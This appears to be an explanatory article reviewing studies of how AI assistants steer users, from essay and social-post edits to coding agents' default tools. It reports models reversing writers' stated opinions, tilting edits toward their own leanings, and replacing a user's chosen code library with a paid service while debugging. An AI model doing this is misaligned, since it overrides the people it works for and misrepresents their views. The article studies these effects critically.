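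The paper's claim that models alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits applies mainly to prompts that also included the expert's comments. With a plain grammar request, Gemini's shift was 0.012 and GPT-5 mini's was 0.013, measured with Google's embedding model. Adding the comments raised these to 0.033 and 0.042. The comments dealt largely with argument and organisation. In one that Kashefi and colleagues reproduce, the expert told the writer that their position was unclear and that the essay had no rebuttal. A model that receives such comments along with a request to revise for grammar has conflicting instructions, and strengthening the argument is a reasonable way to follow the comments.

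### Counting replaced words

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares how often each word appears in two texts. If a word has frequency p in the draft and q in the revision, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where each sum runs over all the words in its text. Suppose a writer changes "I think cars help" to "I think vehicles help". Each word has a frequency of 1/4 in its own version. The three shared words contribute nothing, because p, q and m are all 1/4 and log₂(1) is 0. For "cars", m is 1/8, so the word contributes 1/4 × log₂(2) = 1/4 to the first sum. "Vehicles" contributes the same to the second, and the divergence is ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 1/4 = 0.25. The writer replaced a quarter of the words. Identical word counts give 0, and two texts with no words in common give 1.

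Most of the human revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general instruction and the expert's comments, Claude's revisions averaged 0.476, and Abdulhai and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times the human level. With the minimal instruction and comments, the averages were 0.570 for Claude, 0.576 for Gemini and 0.616 for GPT-5 mini. Claude replaced more words when told to make a "minimal" revision than when just told to revise, which again suggests that the models took "rewrite" literally.

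The paper's averages may be square roots of the divergence, so 0.476 can't be read as "48% of the words". The paper labels them "mean distance", the usual name for the square root, which some software reports instead of the divergence. In the example above, the square root would be 0.5. If the paper's figures are square roots, Claude's corresponds to a divergence of about 0.23 and the human range to 0.04–0.09. The models still replaced far more words than the writers did.

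Word counts are also a poor measure of meaning. "The car hit the bus" and "the bus hit the car" have a divergence of zero. Adding "not" to the thesis of a 500-word essay barely changes the score, while replacing "cars" with "vehicles" throughout changes it noticeably.

Counts of word classes are easier to interpret. In the general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. The writers typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. An essay that loses half its pronouns has probably lost many phrases like "I think" and "my grandmother", so it reads as less personal even if it argues the same case.

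### Did the meaning change?

Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and two studies have drawn opposite conclusions from the same embedding model, MiniLM. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. The MiniLM similarity between a story and its rewrite averaged 0.84 to 0.90, depending on which model rewrote it, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). Van Nuenen took this to confirm that the rewrites mainly changed the form. Abdulhai and colleagues interpreted the shifts they measured with MiniLM as changes in meaning.

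The studies disagree partly because they measure change differently. Van Nuenen's stories concern different events, so a high score mostly shows that a rewrite still tells the same story. The score might barely fall if the rewrite changed the moral or softened a complaint. The Pittsburgh essays are all about self-driving cars, so changes in wording stand out more, and even a change of tone can look large on a plot. Neither result shows whether the models changed what the writers were arguing.

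Abdulhai and colleagues also present essays in which a model changed a claim when revising for grammar, and they describe the arrows' common direction as support for self-driving cars. These examples are better evidence of changes in meaning than the arrows, but they don't show how often a model reversed a writer's conclusion. The arrows can't show this either, because a direction in an embedding has no label. When every essay answers the same question, a shift toward formality and a shift toward supporting self-driving cars may look the same. Drafts on twenty topics would help separate the two, since a shift toward formality should appear in all twenty. Scoring each text's stance before and after revision would be more direct.

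The plots may also exaggerate how well the arrows line up. They use principal component analysis to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, keeping the directions in which the points vary most and discarding the rest. In van Nuenen's comparable plot of style measurements, the two axes retain about 60% of the variation. If the team included the models' revisions when fitting the axes, the difference between human and AI text would have influenced the axes, and the plot would emphasise whatever the AI revisions have in common. Calculating the average arrow in the full embedding space would avoid this problem.

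Even a well-measured difference between the AI and human revisions isn't necessarily a distortion. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim for the text the person would have written with enough time and effort. The writers' second drafts only approximate that text, because each session lasted about an hour, and Kashefi and colleagues cite research showing that inexperienced writers mostly revise wording and leave their main ideas alone. Some of the AI's extra changes may be ones that the expert asked for and the writer never made. Asking the original writers to compare the two revisions would help distinguish unwanted changes from welcome ones.

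### Writers who chose how much help to take

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to a chat assistant and 45 to write without AI. Many of those with access hardly used it. Before running the analysis, the team separated heavy users from everyone else based on the chat logs, the essays, and how much people said they had used the assistant. The reported test statistics imply that 26 of the 55 were heavy users.

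Neutral essays, which took no side on the question, were 68.9% more common among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the people without AI had written neutral essays, about 51% of heavy users would have. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people without AI and found the writing no less of a struggle.

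As with the writers who refused every autocomplete suggestion, the participants chose how heavily to use the assistant. People with no strong view about money may have been happier to hand the essay over, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Invented figures show how much this could matter:

| Group | Neutral essays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 13 of 45 | 29% |
| Access, heavy use | 13 of 26 | 50% |
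| Access, light or no use | 3 of 29 | 10% |

In this example, the assistant changed nobody's essay, and people who were already undecided used it more. Heavy users are therefore 73% more likely to write a neutral essay than people without access, which is close to the real result. Across everyone with access, however, 16 of 55 essays (29%) are neutral, the same share as among people without access. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would preserve the randomisation, but it would dilute any real effect by including people who ignored the assistant.

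Some of the evidence counts against so extreme an explanation. If heavy users had simply been a different sort of person, the remaining participants should have differed from the control group in the opposite way, but their scores on creativity and voice were similar to the control group's. It also makes sense that people who let a model write much of an essay don't recognise their own voice in it. The finding about neutrality is more doubtful. The paper gives p-values of .017 in one place and .036 in another, and an earlier version, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reports on only 50 participants. If the team decided to recruit more people after seeing the earlier results, the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

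Light and heavy use are also hard to separate. One participant classed as a light user submitted a draft for feedback, and the finished essay opens with two sentences the model wrote. Another asked how money leads to happiness, and the model replied neutrally that the relationship was "complex and multifaceted". The participant used ideas from the reply but argued that money can make people happy.

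The team also studied peer reviews, which have professional consequences, of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. For each paper, it compared a review that detection software judged to be human-written with one judged to be AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and mentioned reproducibility more often and clarity less often. Differences between papers can't explain these gaps, because both reviews were of the same paper. But the conference had banned AI-written reviews, and reviewers who ignored the ban may have been less careful, or more generous, than those who followed it.

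### Do different writers end up sounding alike?

The models that revised the Pittsburgh essays were small, inexpensive and now out of date. Van Nuenen used larger models and counted 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and words for emotion. When asked to improve a story, all three models moved the average for each feature in the same direction as one another. They used fewer first-person pronouns and contractions, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. For example, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". Models from three companies share this tendency, so subtracting one model's result from another's, as in the database example, would hide much of it.

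Van Nuenen also measured variety and found that Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features and were on average 9% closer to the centre of the group. Contractions became rarer in transcribed speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, so both kinds of story moved toward a common style. A program that tried to match each rewrite to its source by style succeeded 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4, 1.7% for Claude and 1.0% for Gemini, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

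Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The instruction worked better on features the models tend to add than on those they tend to remove, such as first-person pronouns. In one case it backfired, and Claude turned a plain account of messaging an unhappy stranger into literary prose. The study has no human editor for comparison, and a copy editor might also expand contractions and vary the vocabulary. The results therefore establish that the models' edits share a direction, but not how much further they go than ordinary editing.

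A common style may be much closer to how some people already write than to how others do. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to complete writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western styles of writing and saved the Americans more time. An average over all 118 people would understate the change in the Indian participants' writing, because the Americans already wrote in a more Western style. The study is also a clearer case of steering than the rewritten stories, since participants were free to reject the suggestions and their writing changed anyway.

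The evidence that AI makes writing less varied is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, concludes that controlled experiments give only "partial support" to the idea that AI makes writing more alike. It cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, in which style converged but the core content stayed the same. The effect may also depend on the kind of model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the feedback-trained version made the essays significantly less diverse.

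The effect also seems smaller in everyday use than in experiments where a model rewrites everything. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined whether research abstracts still carry traces of their authors' native languages. These traces are weaker in abstracts written since language models became common than in earlier ones, but having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened them by more than that difference. The paper treats its rewriting result as an upper bound, since some researchers don't use AI to write and those who do probably use it on selected passages.

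## Shifts of opinion when AI polishes a post

For the essays about self-driving cars, an arrow between two embeddings doesn't show whether a revision changed the writer's side of the argument. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured that more directly by scoring the opinion in a text before and after a model edited it. They tested nine models from five families (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) on 13 contested topics. Every model had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning, but most still pulled posts toward one side of many topics.

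The original texts came from two older collections that label each text as for, against or neither. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only texts that took a side. The models had to improve tweets from one collection, which covers abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They had to turn single sentences from the other into posts. Those sentences came from websites and covered abortion and seven policy questions, such as gun control and school uniforms. Each model received three differently worded requests for every text and answered each one five times. For a topic with 200 tweets on each side, that makes 6,000 edited versions per model.

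### Scoring an opinion from 0 to 1

A score of 0 means against and 1 means in favour. Five classifiers produce it, each built on a different embedding model. A classifier has two reference points for a topic: the average embedding of the human texts in favour and the average embedding of those against. If s₁ and s₀ are a new text's similarities to these two points, and T is a constant fitted on labelled texts, then

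score = exp(s₁/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₀/T)].

If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.58 and T is 0.05, the score is about 0.69, which is on the "in favour" side. The final score is an average of the five classifiers' scores, with more weight on the more accurate classifiers.

The bias of a single edit is the post's score after the edit minus its score before, β = y − x. In one tweet with the hashtag "feminist", the writer complained that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". The tweet scored 0.704. A Llama model's rewrite, in which the writer was "proud to stand up" for such a world, scored 0.965, so β was 0.261.

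This example also shows a weakness in the measure. The score is the classifiers' confidence about which side a text is on, which may be lower for a sarcastic post than an earnest one. The writer may have been just as committed a feminist before the edit. But if edits only made posts clearer, they would move the scores of opposing posts in opposite directions, and the changes would tend to cancel in an average over both sides. That is a good reason to use equal numbers of posts for and against, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did.

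### Separating an average pull from odd posts and prompts

Averaging all 6,000 values of β would give the right sort of quantity but make it look more certain than it is, because the 15 edited versions of one tweet resemble each other. If the model always turns a joke into a sincere statement, that one misunderstood tweet would count as 15 separate pieces of evidence. The wording of the request also matters, since "make the following post more engaging" invites bigger changes than "improve the following post".

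A mixed-effects model handles this by splitting each shift into parts:

β = a + b × (original stance) + (effect of this text) + (effect of this request) + noise.

The term a is the average pull, and b allows posts in favour to move differently from posts against. For a to be the average over both sides, the two stances need balanced codes such as −½ and +½, because with 0 and 1 it would describe only the side coded 0. The effects of texts and requests vary around zero, so a tweet that always moves a long way adds to the estimated variation among tweets instead of counting as 15 independent signs of bias. Three requests are too few to show how much wording matters in general, so the estimates apply most safely to similar requests.

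### Which way the posts moved

Gemma 3 12B, the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed most closely, shifted the tweets in favour of abortion, feminism, action on climate change, Clinton and Trump, and against atheism. The smaller Llama model and Ministral behaved similarly. Qwen3-8B shifted the tweets little on average, except for a moderate shift toward feminism. On the policy questions, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts toward gun control and marijuana legalisation and away from the death penalty.

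Some edits reversed the post's stance. A Ministral model rewrote a tweet that mocked alarm about melting ice and carried the hashtag "climatechangehoax". The new version called the thinning ice alarming and ended with "ClimateAction". The table gives the percentage of edited versions that reversed the original stance, for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | GPT-5.6: against → for | GPT-5.6: for → against |
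|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0 | 1.3 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on feminism and gun control still went overwhelmingly toward support.

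The main analysis excludes all of these reversals, on the assumption that people would seldom publish a post contradicting their own view. That makes sense for estimating what reaches readers, but it hides much of what the models do. For Gemma's edits of posts about feminism, it discards three-fifths of the edited anti-feminist posts and estimates the shift from the rest. Suppose an anti-feminist post scores 0.30 and three edits of it score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. Their average shift is 0.15. Dropping the 0.60 edit because it crossed 0.5 cuts the average to 0.075. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the analysis with the reversals included and found the same general pattern, so the restriction mainly affects the measured size of the bias.

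### Do the edits follow the model's own opinions?

To test whether the shifts follow the models' own leanings, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the models' opinions separately. They asked the models for "a statement about" each topic, made the answer begin with "I believe that", and scored it with the same classifiers. These scores had a moderate positive correlation with the average bias in the models' edits, so models whose statements were more favourable to a topic tended to shift posts further in its favour.

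This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's own leaning gets into work it does for somebody else, but it's weak. A correlation of 0.4, for example, would mean that stated opinions account for only about 16% of the variation in bias. The comparison covers four models and six topics, or 24 points. Even if those points were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.4 would run from about 0 to 0.69. They aren't independent, because the models hold similar opinions, so the effective sample size is closer to six.

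Using the same classifiers for both measurements creates another problem. If they tend to rate any smooth, model-written paragraph about feminism as supportive, they would score both the model's own statement and its edits of other people's posts too high. The two scores would then be correlated even if the model's opinion had no effect on its edits. Having human readers score the statements while the classifiers score the edits would remove this problem. Random scoring errors, by contrast, would make a real correlation look smaller.

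Atheism didn't fit the pattern, because the models wrote favourably about it when asked but tended to edit posts against it. The published examples suggest that this may happen without any opinion about religion, if a model makes everything warmer and more uplifting and so makes mockery of religion sound religious. Ministral turned a tweet arguing that the crucifixion had started nothing but the Dark Ages into a musing on how it "became the cornerstone of hope for billions". Gemma turned a flat denial that Jesus was real into a remark about how his story continues to inspire people.

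The same tendency could explain why Gemma moved posts in favour of both Clinton and Trump, which a consistent political leaning would not predict. It might also soften demands for executions. It explains less about gun control, where neither side is obviously more cheerful. Researchers could separate warmth from opinion by collecting friendly atheist posts and angry religious ones, then checking whether the edits still moved them toward religion. The exception does not hold for every model, since GPT-5.6 Luna reversed more posts toward atheism than away from it, though both rates were low.

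### How much could be scoring error?

The classifiers put 86.6% of the tweets and 90.1% of the website sentences on the correct side. They did worst on feminism, at 81.6%, the topic where the models also seemed to reverse the most opinions. A classifier that misreads nearly one post in five could by itself produce a fair number of apparent reversals. Errors at that rate could account for roughly all of GPT-5.6 Luna's 18.8% reversal rate if almost all of them fell on anti-feminist posts. Gemma's 60.8% is much too high for classifier error to explain, unless the classifiers read edited posts far less accurately than human-written ones.

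That possibility remains open because the accuracy figures are for human-written texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested abortion classifiers built on tweets on website sentences, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%, so a change of format does little harm, but model-written posts may differ from human ones in other ways.

They also tested whether the scores respond to a known slant. They put one of six statements at the start of Gemma's instructions, from "You strongly support conservative views" to its liberal counterpart, and compared the results with the neutral version. As the statements became more liberal, the edits moved toward Clinton and away from Trump. With the conservative ones, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The measure therefore detects a planted bias and its direction. This doesn't establish that it reads zero when there is no bias,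 because a measure that always read too high would still respond to the slant. Qwen3-8B's small average shifts on most of the tweets are more reassuring on that point, since they show that editing a post doesn't automatically raise its score.

Having people read the edited posts would settle more of this. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tried something similar on a small scale. They gave a model a position on a five-point scale, had it write an argument, and had the same model read the argument in a fresh session and report the position. Nine people then read 100 of the arguments, all written by GPT-5.4 about whether "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model's task was to agree with abandoning AI, most of the readers thought all 20 of its arguments disagreed. When the task was to disagree, GPT-5.4 consistently reported strong disagreement that the people didn't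 see. So on this one proposition, part of the measured change came from the writing and part from how the model read it. Embedding classifiers may make different mistakes from a chat model, but there's no reason to assume they make none.

### Toward the middle or away from it

An edit can also change how strong an opinion sounds without favouring either side. Suppose a model moves every score a fifth of the way toward 0.5. A post at 0.9 drops to 0.82 and one at 0.1 rises to 0.18. With equal numbers of each, the average stays the same. With three posts at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.66, and a researcher could mistake this compression for a bias against the topic. Balancing the sample by label reduces this risk, but the average could still shift if one side's posts start closer to the middle.

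Edited opinions seem to shift from moderate to extreme more often than from extreme to moderate. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all nine models they tested. For GPT-5.4, the two shifts accounted for 32.8% and 0.2% of all outcomes, respectively. This is partly because a model that has to write an argument for "agree" will naturally produce something one-sided, and it has no original post to stay close to.

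The study of British writers in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* avoids both that problem and the classifiers. Each writer composed a paragraph about a political proposition, then got an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted paragraphs. Writers had changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. In a follow-up, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme, compared with 6.2 when the AI was told to preserve the writer's position, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

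Such a change is steering even when it has no political direction, because writers publish stronger opinions than they wrote themselves. It is unclear whether they would endorse this. Most writers disliked the general idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, but warning them about it did not reduce their preference for the AI text.

Stance and tone can also change in different ways. In *CLEAR* (2025), the arguments that Llama 3.1 improved were slightly closer to neutral in sentiment than the originals, and in the essay experiment about money, heavy users of AI more often took no side. Neither result contradicts the British one, because a paragraph can be calm in tone and still express a very confident opinion, and an essay that a model largely writes from scratch differs from an opinion it has edited.

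A tool with a narrower job might shift opinions less, since grammar requests without the expert's comments moved the self-driving-car essays much less than rewriting did. LinkedIn's button for improving posts was one of the products the tweet experiment imitated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that in July 2026 the company was replacing its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader that leaves the user's voice unchanged. Nobody has yet compared the two tools on scores like these.

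### One sentence in Grok's instructions

An assistant's slant can also come from the company that deploys it. On X, readers can press "Explain this post" and get three short points of context from Grok, xAI's model. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt this feature from the instructions X publishes for it. They ran it five times on each of 78 old tweets about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 points by the side they supported.

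Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. More than half of its points on pro-life posts supported the post and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% for pro-choice posts. A mixed-effects model estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the instructions' four guidelines about what makes a good answer, one at a time. When they removed the guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the gap shrank by 20 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Removing any of the others had no comparable effect. This is much stronger causal evidence than the correlation with stated opinions, because only one sentence of the instructions changed, while the posts and the model stayed the same.

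The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream one, and another model might have applied the same guideline differently, so the slant seems to come from the combination of model and instruction. Anyone who tested Grok without X's instructions would probably have missed the slant. The audit covers one topic and posts from about 2016, and it doesn't assess whether Grok's points were true. Accurate points can still favor one side, but accuracy alone wouldn't explain why one general sentence changed which side got more of Grok's points.

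### From one edit to a whole network

If the same assistant edits posts for millions of people, small shifts in one direction could add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly average their initial opinion with what they read from others. Their addition is an AI that edits every post before anyone reads it. In the simplest version, the edit is

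f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v,

where x is the opinion a person holds, v is the opinion the AI leaves unchanged, and m is how much of the person's opinion survives. Take m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, and let everyone start at 0.5. A single edit gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, a shift of 0.04.

Now suppose everybody puts a weight of 0.3 on their initial opinion and 0.7 on the edited posts they read. After one round, opinions are at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.528. People then write new posts from 0.528, the AI edits those as well, and the next round reaches about 0.544. The process stops where an opinion reproduces itself:

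x = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.8x + 0.14), so 0.44x = 0.248 and x ≈ 0.564.

The final shift is 0.064, about 1.6 times the effect of one edit. Opinions don't move all the way to 0.7 because people keep giving some weight to their initial opinions. If that weight is 0.6 instead, the final shift is only about 0.024, less than the effect of one edit. With this AI, the network amplifies the bias only when the weight is below about 0.44.

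The formula assumes that the AI draws every opinion toward v, but the evidence above suggests that real edits often push opinions outward. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits, on a network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts where only some users edited their posts. Average opinion still moved in the direction of the bias, in one case by 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. Such a ratio can be large because the average effect of a single edit is small. If edits push some people's opinions up and others' down, that average may be close to zero even when individual posts change a lot.

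These results come from a model, not from observations of society. The connections between accounts are real, but the researchers chose how stubborn people are, what they believed at the start and how many of them use the AI. They also assumed that users publish every edit and that readers take the edited opinion as the writer's own. There is some evidence for one step in this process, the effect of AI-written text on readers. In another follow-up to the British study, nearly 8,000 people read short political paragraphs, and the AI-written ones moved their opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the human-written ones did. But opinions moved toward whichever side the paragraph took, so this effect would shift the average opinion of a population only if the edits leaned one way.

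## Coding assistants' default languages, libraries and tools

Technical choices in software are much easier to count than shifts in opinion. Researchers need a classifier to tell which way a model has moved an opinion, and classifiers make mistakes. But a program that uses a *library*, a package of ready-made code, normally names it near the top, so a text search will find it. Researchers can usually list the alternatives too, because most jobs, such as storing records or sending email, have a handful of well-known tools.

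Early technical choices also become hard to reverse. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a new library brings in the other libraries it relies on, along with their bugs and security flaws, and that someone then has to keep up with the updates. The rowing club could switch databases in the first hour by changing a few lines, but after a year it would have to move every member's records and rewrite whatever depends on them. An assistant that consistently favours one tool at the start of projects may therefore affect their direction for years.

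### Python where it fits badly

Twist and colleagues found strong defaults in the eight older models they tested, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. They gave the models 525 Python tasks that didn't name the libraries needed. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which would encourage this, but other wordings gave similar results. The models' range of libraries was about as wide as the tasks called for. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, which Twist and colleagues call surprisingly few, and the reference solutions used 34.

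The results for programming languages are more convincing. The team asked eight models to "write the initial code" for five projects in which speed or control over memory matters, such as a low-latency trading platform. Programmers usually prefer languages like C++ or Rust for such work because Python runs more slowly. Each model answered 100 times per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, including seven of the eight for the trading platform. None of the models used Rust in any answer.

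For these projects, the models seldom used the language they recommended. They rarely ranked Python highly when asked for the best languages, and their first choice matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. They may have interpreted "initial code" as a quick sketch, for which Python is a sensible choice. But the user's next request will probably build on that sketch, and the project will then be in Python unless somebody starts again.

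The gap is harder to judge for libraries because Twist and colleagues measured it with rank correlations, which need several items to compare. In the database project, all eight models used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of their answers, so there was almost nothing to rank.

### Cloud services and the Gini index

A cloud service can tie a project to one company's prices, whereas a library is often free. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied which companies' services models build into code. They collected 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition and payment processing, each with at least five providers. From these they generated 17,014 prompts for seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some prompts asked for new code without naming a service, and the rest supplied code that already used one.

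For new code, the team measured how unevenly each model spread its choices with the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. If n providers are sorted from least to most used, and xᵢ is the number of programs that use provider i, then

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

An even split gives 0. The table shows three ways in which 100 programs could divide among five providers.

| Programs using each provider | Gini index |
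|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 5, 15, 80 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the middle provider has a weight of 0 and the top two have weights of 2 and 4, so the index is (2 × 15 + 4 × 80) / (5 × 100) = 0.70. The highest possible value with n providers is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.80 for five providers and approaches 1 as n grows.

The median index across models and scenarios was 0.80. That value could mean that one of five providers got every program, or that four of twenty shared the programs equally. The number of providers includes every one that any of the seven models used in the scenario, so a single odd choice by one model raises the index for the others. Each provider's share of the programs is easier to interpret. In speech recognition, for example, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's programs used Google's service.

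An even split is also an unrealistic baseline, since developers don't use all providers equally either. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' choices for cloud hosting with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the market and more than 30% of the generated programs. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but only 2% of the programs. Market share includes large companies whose needs differ from those of someone asking for a short Python program, and the prompts asked for "open-source services", an odd way to request a commercial cloud. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the models were doing more than copying what is popular. (Whether a model favours its own maker's services is a separate question, which Catal and colleagues tested directly.)

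### Swapping a service the user had already chosen

The project began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a smart home voice-control program built on Dragonfly, a free framework. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service, while GPT-3.5 found the missing lines and left Dragonfly in place.

Zhang and colleagues found 11,582 such replacements in 571,057 responses to prompts that contained code, a rate of 2.0%. The rate was highest when a model was debugging the code or translating it into Java, and fell to 0.3% when it was adding tests or features. Even a 2% risk could matter over a whole project, because if each request carried that risk independently, 35 requests would give about an even chance of at least one replacement. Real risks vary with the task, and newer models may do better or worse.

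These replacements are clearer cases of steering than choices made in an empty project, because the user's code shows which provider they had chosen. They are weaker evidence that models prefer particular providers. Google was the most common replacement but accounted for only 14.9% of the total, and the providers that models switched to did not significantly match the ones they chose for new code. Many of the replacements may be by-products of models rewriting more than the user asked for.

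The average replacement rate was roughly 30% on a smaller set of prompts, about half of which the team had picked because they triggered replacements. Asking the model for a fair and objective answer raised the rate to about 44%, while telling it which service to keep cut the rate to 10%.

### What coding agents install

Coding agents install tools themselves, so their defaults go straight into the project. Ong and Vikati (2026) gave three Claude models 100 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", covering 20 tool categories and four starter projects. Repeated runs produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had a clear first choice. The study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, comes from their firm, Amplifying, which sells such benchmarks to tool makers.

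GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code, accounted for 94% of the choices in its category, and Stripe accounted for 91% of those for payments. Redux, a well-known library for managing data in web pages, was never the first choice. The most common choice overall was to write the feature from scratch instead of using a product. Custom code appeared in 12 categories and made up 252 of the 2,073 choices, though it led in only three: feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), authentication and real-time updates. Claude Code sorted the responses, and a manual check of 50 labelled "custom" found that about 80% were labelled correctly. If that rate holds for all 252, about 200 were custom, still more than the 152 for GitHub Actions. This comparison favours custom code, however, because it can be chosen in any category and a product only in its own.

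Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their method can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data. The models may choose GitHub Actions because it's the best option for these projects, because they have seen it so often, or both. But frequency alone is unlikely to explain every choice. For connecting a JavaScript project to a database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose a newer tool, Drizzle, every time. These percentages are based on only about a dozen answers per model. Ong and Vikati suggest that the preference changed because newer models have seen newer data. However, Amplifying's July report lists the same data cutoff for both models, August 2025, so later stages of training may have shifted the preference.

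When the July report on Claude Fable 5 repeated the questions, the share of custom code rose from 11% for Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% for Fable. For caching (keeping copies of data where a program can reach them quickly), Sonnet never wrote its own solution, while Fable did so 57% of the time. In one case, Fable gave a good engineering reason: the project ran as a single process, so a small cache in memory was enough, and Redis, the usual product, could replace it later. In another, it wrote its own login system because the service it had considered needed "an account and API keys only you can create". The test had no user who could create them, so these figures probably overstate how often Fable would build from scratch when a person is there to sign up.

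Comparing Claude with other agents helps separate its habits from those of coding agents in general. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's Codex in 12 mostly different categories. Their most common choice was the same in seven, and in six of those it was custom code. They agreed much less on named products. For example, Claude chose Twilio for 59% of text-message and notification features, and Codex chose it for 25%. A developer who switches agents may therefore get different products but a similar amount of custom code.

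Defaults also depend on whether a question is asked in English or Chinese. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked three agents the same 60 questions in both languages. Translation changed the first choice in 30% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, 47% for Kimi K3 and 61% for GLM-5.2, the last two being Chinese models. Repeating a question in the same language also changes some answers, but translation changed more, by about 10, 18 and 26 percentage points respectively. The answers in Chinese often added suppliers that work inside China, which would help a developer in Shanghai but might mislead a Chinese speaker building an app in Toronto.

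### Established projects leave less room

All of these tests used short tasks or nearly empty projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents had proposed to real public projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to the project's list of requirements. Together, the agents used 3,988 different outside libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in earlier tests.

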